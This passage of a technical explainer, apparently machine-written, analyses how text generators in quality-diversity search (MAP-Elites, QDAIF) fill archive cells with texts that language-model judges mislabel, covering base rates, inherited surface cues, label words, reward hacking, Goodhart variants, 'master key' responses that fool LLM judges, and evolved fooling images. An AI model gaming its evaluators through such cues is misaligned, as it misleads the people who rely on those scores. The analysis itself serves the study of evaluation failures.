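# How generators exploit the descriptor judge in AI-feedback quality-diversity search

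## What is quality-diversity search with AI feedback, and what does the descriptor judge do?

Quality-diversity search is a family of methods from evolutionary computation that look for many good solutions instead of a single best one. The user names one or more traits in which the solutions should differ, the method divides the range of those traits into categories, and the search tries to find a good solution for each category. Early users applied it to problems such as robot design, where a program can compute both how well a design performs and how tall or heavy it is. Since 2023 researchers have also applied it to prose and poetry, where language models do the measuring. One model writes the texts, and the same model or another one rates each text and assigns it to a category. Researchers call these ratings AI feedback.

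The descriptor judge is the model that decides which category a text belongs in. A text can show signs of a trait, such as a keyword, a tone of voice or an explicit declaration, without having the trait. If the judge relies on those signs, it puts the text in the wrong category. A search that runs for thousands of rounds may then end with many categories full of misclassified texts, while its statistics will still look fine.

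### MAP-Elites

Much of the work on text builds on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) was the first to describe in detail. The algorithm needs two functions. The fitness function f(x) scores the quality of each candidate x. The descriptor function d(x), which Mouret and Clune write as b(x), gives the candidate's position on the traits of interest. In their running example, x is the plan of a robot, f(x) is the robot's speed, and d(x) is its height, weight and energy use. MAP-Elites divides the range of d into a grid of cells, called the archive. Each cell holds at most one candidate, called its elite, which is the best found for that cell so far.

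For a case with text, suppose someone wants a collection of short answers to the question whether the state should make voting compulsory, running from strongly against to strongly for. Now x is a piece of text, f(x) is how good an answer it is, d(x) is where it stands between the two poles, and the archive is a single row of cells. The search starts with a batch of initial texts, puts each in its cell, and then repeats five steps:

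1. Pick an elite at random from the archive as the parent.
2. Vary it to produce a new text x′.
3. Compute the quality f(x′).
4. Compute the descriptor d(x′) and find the cell it falls in.
5. Keep x′ if that cell is empty, or if f(x′) is higher than the quality of the cell's current occupant, which x′ then replaces. Otherwise discard x′.

A new text competes only with the occupant of its own cell so that, by design, a mediocre defence of compulsory voting can survive alongside a brilliant attack on it. Any text, however bad, can fill an empty cell (step 5), and every elite is equally likely to become a parent, whatever its quality (step 1).

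Parents regularly produce offspring for cells other than their own. In Mouret and Clune's experiment with small neural networks, most elites had parents fairly close by in the grid, but their full lineages passed through many different regions. They think this is part of why MAP-Elites works, since a solution in one cell can be a stepping stone to a better one elsewhere. In the same experiment, MAP-Elites filled more cells, and with better solutions, than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling and an older diversity method, though they presented these data as preliminary.

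Two numbers usually summarise the state of an archive. Let C be the set of all cells, A the set of cells with an occupant, and x_c the elite in cell c. Then

coverage = |A| / |C|

QD score = Σ f(x_c), summed over all c in A

To calculate coverage, Mouret and Clune divide the number of filled cells by the number that could be filled, because some cells may be impossible to fill (no robot can have certain combinations of height and weight). For text, nobody knows how many cells could be filled, so researchers divide by the total number of cells. The QD score formula here is the standard one, as given in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026). If the voting archive has 20 cells and 15 are filled with solutions whose average quality is 0.8, coverage is 0.75 and the QD score is 12.

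Neither formula has a term for whether x_c actually has the trait its cell represents, so both rely on d being correct. This hardly matters for a robot's height, but it matters a good deal for a stance on compulsory voting, because a person or a model has to read the text and decide what the stance is.

### Language models in the loop

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2024) used language models to generate variations, judge their quality and assign their descriptors. They tested this method, QDAIF, on opinions about eating vegetables, short stories about a spy and a politician, and poems. The opinions are the closest match to the voting archive.

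The generator in the opinion and story experiments was a 13-billion-parameter model that continues the text it is given. To get a new opinion, Bradley and colleagues gave it a prompt with three existing texts, under the line "Here is a random opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", and let it write a fourth. Prompting with examples is called few-shot prompting, and using it to produce new texts from existing ones is called language model crossover. At first the examples were three hand-written seed texts: one recommended vegetables, one said they taste bad, and one expressed no opinion. After 50 rounds of initialisation, the examples came from the archive. Each run lasted 2,000 rounds, and Bradley and colleagues repeated it with five random seeds.

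A second model, with 70 billion parameters and extra training in following instructions, judged each text by answering two separate questions. The first was a yes-or-no question about quality. In the story experiments, it described a good story as one with flow, an interesting plot and no repeated sentences. In the opinion experiments, the question was only whether the text was about someone's liking or disliking of vegetables, with an explanation. Quality in such a search means only what this question covers, so for the opinions it meant little beyond being on topic.

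The second question concerned the descriptor. For the opinions the model had to determine the sentiment of the text and write "positive" or "negative"; for the stories it had to choose between "horror" and "romance", or between a happy ending and a tragedy. QDAIF does not just record the chosen word. It uses the probabilities that the model gives to the two possible words, and these turn a two-way choice into a position on an axis. For the voting archive, with the labels "for" and "against", the calculation would be

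z = log p("for") − log p("against")

d(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = p("for") / (p("for") + p("against"))

The paper's main text describes the measure in words, as the log probability of the responses, so this exact normalisation is an inference from the printed results. The sample texts in the appendices have descriptor values such as 0.500, 0.562, 0.622, 0.679, 0.731 and 0.881, which the formula gives for z = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 2. The quality scores fall on the same values, which suggests that f(x) is calculated from "yes" and "no" in the same way.

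The descriptor judge's measurement depends only on how the two labels compare with each other. There is no third answer for a text that has neither trait, so every text gets a position. One output in the story experiments consisted only of a web address, yet it received 0.562 on the axis from tragic to happy endings. The descriptor judge could not reject it, but its quality score was 0.037, so any half-decent story in that cell would have kept it out.

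Second, the axis measures the judge's confidence in one word over the other, not how strongly the writer feels. Among the opinions, a tepid two-sentence text that called plant-based foods good and recommended them for children scored 0.999. The much warmer seed text, which said "highly recommend" and praised micronutrients, scored the same. Both scored near 1 because they are clearly positive. In the voting archive, the cells labelled "strongly for" would hold texts that the judge classifies as "for" with high confidence, even if their support is mild.

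### Twenty uneven cells

Bradley and colleagues divided the axis into 20 cells of very different widths. Starting from 0, the first four cells are each 0.005 wide, the next three are each 0.01 wide, and the next three end at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50. The upper half mirrors the lower half. The two middle cells therefore cover everything from 0.2 to 0.8, while 14 of the 20 cells are within 0.05 of an end. A text reaches the last cell, above 0.995, only if the judge rates one label at least 199 times as likely as the other.

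The cells are uneven because the judge's probabilities cluster. When Bradley and colleagues tried 20 equal cells on the opinions, most new texts landed near the two ends and the middle cell stayed empty. Uneven cells spread the texts out more evenly and gave a significantly higher QD score. The texts also seemed to cover a wider range of feeling, from finding vegetables "disgusting" to preferring them to meat. For horror against romance, however, equal cells gave the better score. Bradley and colleagues attribute the difference to calibration, meaning how well the model's probabilities track the actual degree of the trait, and they suspect this varies from trait to trait.

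That explanation is plausible, but a QD score can't confirm it. The score depends on where the edges are, so a higher score shows that a search fills one grid more easily than another. It doesn't show which grid is closer to how a reader would sort the texts. Someone setting up the voting archive would have to choose edges without knowing how a particular judge's probabilities behave on that question.

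### One candidate in the voting archive

This example uses the voting archive with these 20 cells, numbered 0 (against) to 19 (for), partway through a run. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

The search draws three elites, say from cells 4, 10 and 16, and places them in a prompt below a line introducing opinion pieces about compulsory voting. The generator continues the prompt with a new text: "Australia fines people who do not vote, and turnout there stays high. I would rather pay a small fine than live under a parliament that half the country never chose."

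The quality judge assesses whether this text is an on-topic opinion with reasons. It assigns a probability of 0.93 to "yes" and 0.046 to "no" (the rest goes to other words), so f(x) = 0.93 / 0.976 = 0.953. The descriptor judge assesses whether the same text is for or against compulsory voting. It assigns 0.90 to "for" and 0.0165 to "against", so d(x) = 0.90 / 0.9165 = 0.982. This value is between the cell edges 0.98 and 0.985, so the text belongs to cell 16.

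Cell 16 already holds one of the three parents, which has a quality of 0.924. The new text has a higher quality, so it replaces that parent. Coverage stays the same and the QD score goes up by 0.029. From the next round on, the text about Australia can appear in prompts as an example.

If the descriptor judge had returned 0.996 and cell 19 had been empty, the text would have entered that cell without competition. Coverage would have risen by a twentieth and the QD score by the full 0.953, over thirty times the actual gain. Early in a run, when many cells are empty, changing the descriptor judge's answer can therefore raise the QD score far more than improving the text.

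The example also shows that the two judges' mistakes have different effects. The judges are easy to confuse because, in the opinion and story experiments, a single model did both jobs with different prompts. An error by the quality judge lets a poor text hold a cell where it does belong, so the archive contains weak arguments. An error by the descriptor judge puts a text, perhaps a very well-written one, in a cell where it does not belong, and the text becomes what may be called a mislabelled elite. A user who opens the "strongly against" end of the archive then finds texts that are not against compulsory voting at all.

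### Fixed labels, and cells chosen in advance

QDAIF also has a version without probabilities. For the poems, Bradley and colleagues used GPT-4 as both writer and judge. The archive had 25 cells, from five genres (haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick, hymn) and five tones (happy, dark, mysterious, romantic, reflective). GPT-4 rewrote a poem from the archive in a different genre and tone. It then rated the result from 1 to 10 and chose the genre and tone it was "closest to" from the two lists. After 200 rounds the QD score was 130, compared with 76 for simply requesting 200 poems. A one-word label is easier to check by eye than a probability, but the judge still has to choose from the lists, so it must label even a free verse poem as one of the five genres.

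Some cells, including those for limericks, stayed empty, so in another version the prompt told GPT-4 to write in a randomly chosen genre and tone. A descriptor is *measured* if a judge determines it by reading the finished text, and *assigned* if the search picks the cell beforehand and files the text there without checking it. The guided poems had a target genre and tone, but their descriptors were still measured, because GPT-4 read each finished poem to determine its cell.

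The judge's label did not always match the target genre. The judge labelled several poems as hymns even though GPT-4 had written them as limericks and they still had five-line verses. Bradley and colleagues think the religious imagery and the number of verses led the judge to choose that label. It isn't obvious which label was right, and maybe neither was. The mismatch is visible only because the judge labelled each poem after it was written. A search with assigned descriptors, such as the red-teaming method Rainbow Teaming, would have put these poems in the limerick cell without recording any mismatch.

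In the voting archive, a measured search would let the generator write a text and then have a judge decide its stance on compulsory voting, so correct placement would depend on the judge's accuracy. An assigned search would instruct the generator to write something strongly against compulsory voting and put the result in cell 0 regardless of what it says, so the text would be in the right cell only if the generator had followed the instruction.

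A measured descriptor need not involve a language model's verdict either. Guo and colleagues place texts using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and computed features such as a sentiment score and a readability grade. With such formulas there is no judge to persuade, but a generator can still exploit them in other ways. It is also hard to think of a formula that could measure something like a stance on compulsory voting.

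### Where the learning happens

The whole field uses the same loop from parent to offspring. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), a paper on generating attacks against language models, describes it as selecting parents from the archive, varying them, and updating the archive with the offspring. None of these steps trains the generator, whose weights normally stay frozen. Guo and colleagues describe QDAIF and similar methods as using language models as fixed black boxes. Their own alternative also keeps the large model frozen and evolves only a small set of about 32,000 numbers that go in front of the prompt.

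The generator's weights are not always frozen. Bradley and colleagues tried training the generator on the archive's best texts during the run, but it didn't help. On the largest story archive, where the maximum QD score is 100, the best version with repeated training reached about 79, compared with 84 for the frozen model. The trained generator probably overfitted to its own earlier output. *EliteReplay* (2026) uses quality-diversity search in reinforcement-learning post-training, which also changes the model's weights.

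In the ordinary case, the search improves only through what the archive keeps and feeds back into the prompts. In round 59 of one run of the horror and romance experiment, the generator wrote a story about a faceless doll covered in red eyes, and the judge placed it near the horror end of the axis, at 0.018. In rounds 502 and 503, the generator wrote two more stories about a creepy doll with scary red eyes, and the judge placed them even closer to the end, at 0.004 and 0.009. The generator's weights were the same in all three rounds, and only the examples in its prompt had changed.

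## Why does the search find texts that the descriptor judge gets wrong?

A quality-diversity search consults the descriptor judge thousands of times, keeps a small part of what the judge has sorted, and builds new prompts from what it kept, so a few mistakes can do more harm than they would if the judge sorted a fixed set of texts once. Mislabelled elites can enter the archive through selection, inheritance, or instruction. In selection, the judge misreads some of the thousands of candidates by chance, and the archive keeps a few of those. In inheritance, a mislabelled elite appears as an example in later prompts, and the generator copies whatever misled the judge. In instruction, the prompt names the target cell, and the generator writes the name of the trait into the text without giving the text the trait.

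Selection needs only a fallible judge and many candidates. Inheritance can begin only after a mislabelled elite enters the archive, whereas instruction can go wrong on the first text.

### Selection among chance errors

Suppose only 1% of the 2,000 candidates generated for the voting archive, or 20 texts, are strongly against compulsory voting. The descriptor judge recognises 90% of them, so it assigns 18 to the right cell. It also wrongly assigns 5% of the other 1,980 texts to that cell, which adds 99. About 85% of the 117 texts assigned to the cell therefore don't belong there. If the judge wrongly accepted only 0.5% of the other texts, it would add about 10 to the 18 correct ones, and about 35% of the total still wouldn't belong.

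In general, let p be the share of candidates that have the trait, a the share of those that the judge accepts, and b the share of the others that it wrongly accepts. Then

false share = (1 − p)b / [(1 − p)b + pa]

With a fixed at 90%, the false share comes out as follows:

| Candidates with the trait | False share if b = 5% | False share if b = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 33% | 5% |
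| 1% | 85% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 85% |

Rare cells have the highest share of errors because a rarer trait means fewer genuine texts, while the number of texts the judge could misread stays almost the same. In the example, the judge is right about 95% of all 2,000 texts, but 85% of the texts it puts in this cell don't belong there. This is a problem because the method's main appeal is that it finds rare items.

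Even if the judge accepted all 20 genuine texts, the share of accepted texts that are false would drop only from 85% to 83%. To reduce it much further, the judge would need a lower false-acceptance rate. Rewriting the judge's prompt can lower that rate somewhat. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports that automatic prompt optimisation with 250 labelled examples raised the precision of the best judge by 3.8% on average, often because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers.

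Whether a 5% false acceptance rate is a fair assumption depends on the judge and the task. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) tested judges on a different task, finding faults in mathematical formulations of optimisation problems, where a false acceptance means calling a sound formulation faulty. A Qwen model caught 87.1% of the faulty formulations but also flagged 53.3% of the sound ones. A more cautious judge flagged only 1.7% of the sound ones but caught 43.2% of the faulty ones. A vote over five answers from DeepSeek-V4-flash gave the best balance, with 93.2% caught and 11.7% wrongly flagged. If 1% of candidates had a trait and judges detected it at these rates, 98%, 80% and 93% of the candidates they accepted would lack it. Stance may well be easier to judge than optimisation, but 5% doesn't look like a harsh assumption.

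Some errors of this kind occurred in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* without any search. In one comparison run, the generator's prompt contained only the three seed texts, in shuffled order, and no texts from an archive. It wrote an opinion in which the speaker felt ashamed of not eating vegetables but twice denied having an opinion about them. The descriptor judge gave this text 0.029 on the axis from negative to positive, which falls in one of the five most negative of the 20 cells. Another text from the same run, whose speaker also denied having an opinion, got 0.378.

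### The first text into an empty cell

The cell keeps only one of the 117 texts. While the cell is empty, the archive admits the first text the judge assigns to it, whatever its quality. If correctly and incorrectly assigned texts arrive in random order, the first has an 85% chance of being incorrectly assigned, and on average five or six incorrectly assigned texts arrive before the first correct one.

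A genuine text that arrives later has to beat the occupant on quality, and by then the occupant is the best text the judge has assigned to that cell. If genuine and mislabeled texts are equally well written on average, a genuine text that arrives after 50 others has a 1 in 51 chance of taking the cell. Competition within the cell improves the writing but doesn't make the label more accurate, so the occupant at the end of the run is as likely to be mislabeled as the first one was, at 85%.

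A fluent mislabelled elite is especially hard to remove. A quality judge that checks for little more than an on-topic opinion, as in the vegetable experiment, can still give a high score to a text with the wrong stance. A correctly labelled text with the same score won't replace it, because MAP-Elites replaces an elite only when a new text scores higher.

Recent work on best-of-n selection, in which a system samples several answers and a judge picks one, suggests that ties and close calls are a weakness of language-model judges. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example in which the best of four answers is worth 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is effectively random and its expected worth is about 0.74. The judge's scores can still correlate well with the truth over a whole dataset, because the judge may distinguish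 easy prompts from hard ones but fail to separate the answers to any one prompt. An archive settles ties in favour of the occupant rather than at random, so a mislabelled elite that arrives early with a top score may keep its cell to the end.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found a related drop among judges of AI research agents, which were less accurate when picking a verified answer from a set with four to seven flawed alternatives than when scoring one pair at a time. Both papers show that accuracy on single items or pairs is a poor guide to what repeated selection produces. They tested judges of quality, however, so they don't show that descriptor judges fail in the same way.

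### Inheritance from mislabelled parents

So far the false-acceptance rate has been constant. It can rise during a run, because the elites become examples for the generator.

A text might begin "Enough is enough!" and attack politicians who let people stay at home on election day. It supports compulsory voting, but the judge mistakes its angry tone for opposition and puts it in the "strongly against" cell. If 15 cells are full and each prompt contains three elites drawn at random, this text appears in one prompt in five. If half of the resulting texts copy the angry opening without opposing compulsory voting, they make up 200 of 2,000 candidates. The judge might make the same mistake on half of those, which adds 100 false claims. The remaining texts add 89 at the original rate of 5%, so the share of false claims rises from 85% to 91%.

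The effect on the better judge is much larger. With a base rate of 0.5%, the remaining texts add only 9 false claims, but the 100 angry ones are still there, and the false share rises from 35% to 86%. A low error rate measured before the run therefore does not rule out a high false share if the generator later finds a single cue that misleads the judge and can copy it.

Genuine elites have descendants too. If the cell's first occupant really is against compulsory voting, and half of the texts written from it share that stance, about 218 of the 2,000 candidates will hold it. The false share for the 5% judge then falls to 31%. The false share therefore depends a good deal on whether a false or a genuine text enters the cell first. The first text is usually false with the 5% judge, but genuine about two times in three with the 0.5% judge.

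The numbers are invented, but generators in these searches do copy surface features. Bradley and colleagues ran some searches without hand-written seed texts. In the experiment on happy and tragic endings, early outputs from these runs included descriptions of titled spy novels. Around round 500, the outputs still named novels but only identified which character was "the suspicious spy" and which "the rich politician". The quality judge gave two of these texts scores of 0.991 and 0.997, although neither told a story.

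The high scores for the book titles were a failure of the quality judge. The descriptor judge also had to place the same two texts on the axis from tragic to happy endings, and it gave them 0.881 and 0.679, although neither has an ending. The text at 0.881 is in a cell that Bradley and colleagues count as "happy" when they compare the judge with human readers. These descriptor scores aren't evidence that the book titles spread *because* they misled the descriptor judge, since their high quality scores explain their survival well enough.

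How quickly features spread also depends on how the search builds its prompts. In the unseeded runs on vegetables, all the texts that Bradley and colleagues showed to human readers contained stray phrases from the prompt, such as "Here is a random opinion piece". When they changed only one of the three examples in the prompt at a time, instead of all three, the evaluated texts did not contain these phrases.

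A cue is most useful to a search if it works regardless of the surrounding text. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measured how often a range of answer-checking judges wrongly accepted such "master key" responses.

### Writing the label into the text

Naming the target cell in the prompt makes genuine texts less rare. Suppose the prompt asks for a text strongly against compulsory voting, and 40% of the results fit. Half of the others open with a declaration such as "As a firm opponent of compulsory voting" and then argue for something else. If the judge accepts 80% of the texts with these false declarations, 5% of the other misses and 90% of the genuine texts, the false share of accepted texts is 41%. This is far better than 85%, but the share would be only 8% if none of the misses opened with such a declaration.

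The instruction to the generator includes the target's label word, which the generator can use in its text. This links the wording to the target in a way that chance errors don't. A vote among several judges may cancel random errors, but it helps less if every judge accepts the label stated in the text.

Some generated texts contain label words. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, a sample poem that GPT-4 classed as a happy ballad includes the line "This happy ballad we thus compose". This doesn't prove that GPT-4 was wrong, since the poem may well be a happy ballad. Another poem in the same set calls the dance of life "a joyful hymn", but GPT-4 still classed it as a ballad, so a single word doesn't determine this judge's label. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites work on the ACES puzzle generator for the claim that language models can manipulate labelling systems.

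### Why the descriptor comes under pressure at all

MAP-Elites does not maximise the descriptor, so a text with a descriptor score of 0.983 has no advantage over one at 0.981 in the same cell. It does select directly for high scores from the quality judge, and this pressure builds up because each replacement raises the score that the next text in that cell has to beat.

The search favours texts that the descriptor judge misreads because an error can place them in an empty cell. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) describes the aim of MAP-Elites as maximising the QD score, and filling an empty cell adds the text's whole quality to that score. Suppose the search generates a middling defence of compulsory voting. If a hundred texts of similar quality have already competed for the cell where it belongs, it has about a 1% chance of entering. If the judge mistakes it for strong opposition and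 the "strongly against" cell is empty, it is certain to enter. Misjudged texts therefore make up a larger share of the archive than of the texts the judge labels.

The cells at the ends of the axis create a second kind of pressure, because a plain statement may not score extremely enough to enter them. In the vegetable experiment, the last cell required a score below 0.005. A text scored 0.011 when it said only that the speaker disliked vegetables and ate meat and ice cream instead. A text that repeated "I hate vegetables" and similar sentences over and over scored 0.001. Both speakers dislike vegetables, so both labels are right, but only the repetitive text qualifies for the last cell, and a generator can produce repetition without any strong feeling behind it.

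### Is it reward hacking?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition for reinforcement learning, where an agent follows a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and receives rewards. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under the true reward function, and J₂(π) the same under a proxy, the imperfect stand-in that the system actually optimises. The two functions are *hackable* on a given set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

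J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change increases the proxy reward but decreases the true one. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although cleaning two rooms is better, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen, no such reversal is possible.

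The definition also applies to archives if they replace policies. The proxy is the QD score computed by the judges. The true score is the same sum, but it counts only elites whose content has the trait of their cell. If one archive contains only a mislabelled elite of quality 0.9 and another contains only a correctly labelled elite of quality 0.5, the first has the higher proxy score (0.9 versus 0.5) but the lower true score (0 versus 0.5). So one fluent text that the judge misplaces is normally enough to make the QD score hackable.

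This also shows how easily a proxy counts as hackable. Skalse and colleagues call unhackability "arguably too strict" as a standard for a safe proxy, and stress that hacking is far from guaranteed even when a proxy is hackable. They prove that on the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two is constant. That proof relies on the mathematics of policies and doesn't apply to archives. On finite sets of policies that differ in what they do, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

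*Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy under which the proxy and true reward are correlated, and defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. For an archive, the natural base policy is a plain request for the same number of texts. Suppose that plain requests correctly fill 8 cells, while the search correctly fills 12 and falsely fills another 6, all at similar quality. The search gives the user more real variety than plain requests do, so it does not count as reward hacking under this definition, even though the archive reports a coverage of 18 and six of those cells contain mislabelled texts.

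The second definition of reward hacking is better for deciding whether to run the search at all, but it is too narrow for someone who wants to read the "strongly against" cell. It doesn't cover every case of descriptor exploitation, in which a search fills cells with mislabelled elites because surface cues satisfy the judge.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. In their basic model, someone accepts every state in which a metric is above a threshold. An end cell works the same way, with the judge's confidence as the metric.

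*Regressional* failure comes from selection among chance errors. M is G plus noise, so selecting for high M also selects for lucky noise. Suppose G is the true strength of a stance and M is the judge's log-odds. If G and the noise are both normally distributed around zero, and the noise has half the variance of G, the best estimate of G is two thirds of M. A text needs log-odds of about 5.3 to enter the last cell, so at that threshold its expected true strength is about 3.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.995. On this estimate, the text is milder than its label but on the right side. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind of failure to beat because Bayes' rule gives the necessary correction, but MAP-Elites doesn't apply it.

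Noise from surface cues may have a thick tail, since one angry phrase might shift the judge's log-odds by a large amount while most phrases do nothing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the damage depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. The damage is weak if the errors are normally distributed. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's own distribution, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M. In an archive with such errors, the end cells would be the worst place to look for strong conviction.

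In *extremal* failure, selection moves into a region where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. Inheritance can lead selection there, and Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolutionary selection as a special form of pressure because each generation produces the candidates for the next. A judge that is reliable on ordinary opinion pieces may misjudge the descendants of a text that fooled it, because they are unlike anything it was tested on.

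*Causal* failure occurs when someone changes the metric, or something connected to it, in a way that breaks its link to the goal. In metric manipulation, one variant, only the metric changes. A clear example is a declaration that the generator adds because it was instructed to. Inheritance is also partly a causal failure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. A model trained to score answers may learn to favor length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. Anger and opposition to compulsory voting may be just as loosely related.

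*Adversarial* failure requires an agent with aims of its own. A generator with frozen weights gains nothing when a text enters the archive, so the term fits poorly, even where the results look like cheating. It would fit better if someone trained the generator on which texts the archive accepts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded adversarial failure from its findings because the models of 2022 were too weak for adversarial strategies, and said its results might not hold for stronger models.

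### Do many niches protect the judge?

An archive is arguably safer than an ordinary search because it divides the selection pressure among many cells. When 2,000 candidates compete for one place, the winner has the highest of 2,000 scores. With 20 cells, each receives 100 candidates on average, and the best of 100 is less likely to have won through a judging error.

The evidence is mixed on whether using an archive makes the quality judge's top scores less extreme. When Bradley and colleagues added a second axis to a story archive, the best quality score was usually lower than with a single axis, as the argument predicts. They suggest that the search spends more of its rounds on empty cells and fewer on improving full ones. But on vegetables and on story endings, the 20-cell archive reached a higher top score more often than a search that kept only the 100 best texts. They credit the variety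 of parents for this.

More cells mean more empty places where a text the judge has misread meets no competition. Finer cells also divide the judge's errors among themselves, so the average false share need not rise, but the errors are spread unevenly. If a second axis sorted the voting texts by type of argument, some combinations of stance and argument might have no genuine members in the entire run. Such a cell stays empty in an archive of robots, but in a text archive the judge's errors can fill it, and any text it holds is then mislabelled.

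Niches limit how far a single cue can spread, because a cue that signals one label can't fill the cells for the opposite label. The search that kept only the 100 best texts about vegetables had no niches, and nearly everything in its last rounds began with "I don't like". In the voting archive, an angry opening that the judge classifies as opposition can still fill the seven narrow cells at the "against" end, which make up 35% of the grid. Small differences in the judge's confidence are enough to spread near-copies across those cells.

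## Where has a search been caught filling categories with items that do not belong there?

Researchers have published two clear cases. In the older one, from 2014, images misled the image classifier that sorted them into categories. In the other, programming puzzles misled a language model that was categorizing them. The image study has far better measurements. The puzzle case is closer to the voting archive, where a language model would also assign categories to text, but the evidence for it is largely what the researchers noticed along the way.

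### Evolving images for a classifier

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used MAP-Elites to evolve images, with one cell for each class that a classifier could recognise. For each image, the classifier divides 100% of its confidence among a fixed list of classes. They used two existing classifiers, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet classifies handwritten digits, with an error rate of 0.94%. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset, and the class it ranks highest is wrong for 42.6% of photographs.

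Unlike a text in the voting archive, a new image competed for every cell at once. It took over each cell where the classifier's confidence in that cell's class was higher than for any earlier image, so one image could hold several cells. The first image had no competition, so it filled every cell, and coverage was 100% before the search had made any progress.

The classifier's confidence served as both judges, determining which class an image belonged to and how good it was. Every gain in confidence counted as an improvement, so this search, unlike the one in the voting archive, directly optimized the descriptor for thousands of generations.

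Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable images and tried two ways of encoding them. In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers, which start out random and mutate independently, so the early images look like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) computes each pixel's colour from its position. A change to the network alters the whole image at once, and the results tend to have symmetry and repeated patterns. Users of the website PicBreeder had bred CPPN images by picking the ones they liked, and many of these look like real objects. AlexNet's labels for them often fitted the names the breeders had chosen, so this encoding could produce images that both people and the classifier recognise.

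| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The evolved digits look like static or abstract strokes, not handwriting. AlexNet was harder to fool with static, but the search still found images that scored at least 99% confidence in 45 classes. With CPPNs, the median confidence was 88.11%, slightly above the 86.7% that AlexNet gave to real photographs it classified correctly. Keeping only the high-confidence images would not have removed the false ones.

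Many of the CPPN images contain some features of their class. The image for "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the one for "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. A person who knows the label can often see what the classifier responded to, but wouldn't think of that label unprompted. Nguyen and colleagues explain that evolution only had to produce features that set a class apart from the others. Repeating a feature also helped, since the classifier's confidence often dropped a little when they removed some of the copies. The opinion that repeated "I hate vegetables" got into the last cell of the vegetable archive in a similar way.

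Their leading explanation for the failure is that a classifier estimates only p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the image x. These probabilities add up to one no matter how strange x is. The classifier can assign "starfish" to a far larger region of possible images than photographs of starfish occupy, and an image deep inside that region gets high confidence even if it resembles no photograph. A model that also estimated p(x), the probability of the image, could lower its confidence for such images.

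The descriptor formula for the voting archive has the same weakness, but p(x) would probably help less with text than with photographs, because a false declaration in fluent English is far less unusual as text than static is as a photograph.

The search did worst on ImageNet's many dog and cat classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. AlexNet was trained on more pictures of dogs and cats, so it may have learned them better. Or the number of similar classes may have made high scores harder to reach, since an image must score high for one breed of spaniel and low for all the others. If the second explanation is right, a judge with only two labels is easier to fool, because a surface cue has to favor one label over only one other.

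### Innovation Engines

Some of the evolved images do resemble their class. Nguyen and colleagues list a chain-link fence, a computer keyboard, a digital clock, a bagel, a strawberry, a ski mask, a spotlight and a monarch butterfly. They built on these successes in a companion paper on Innovation Engines, which combine a neural network with evolutionary search to keep producing new things.

*Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors* (2018) describes an Innovation Engine, which uses the label a network predicts as the descriptor and the network's confidence in that label as the fitness. With AlexNet as the network, the search produced images that look like strawberries, televisions and donuts. The same method had filled an archive with unrecognisable images, using the same kind of classifier and score.

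The difference therefore can't come from the score and probably comes from the class. A strawberry is red, has a simple outline and is covered in small seeds. An image with all the features that separate strawberries from AlexNet's other classes is already close to a picture of a strawberry. The same is true of a keyboard or a chain-link fence, since each is little more than a repeated pattern. Orange on blue also separates starfish from most other classes, but it leaves out the shape. A search that rewards only distinguishing features will give good results for some cells and bad ones for others, and the user can't use the confidence score to distinguish them.

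Knowing an item's category can also affect how a person judges it. Nguyen and colleagues say that some of the images are recognisable once the class label is known. Similarly, someone who opens the "strongly against" cell of the voting archive knows the label before reading the text, and may see opposition in it that they would not otherwise have seen. A fairer check is to ask readers for the text's stance before revealing its cell.

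### Testing the images on other classifiers

If the images exploited quirks of one network, a different network should reject them. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with held-out judges, which were classifiers not used in the search.

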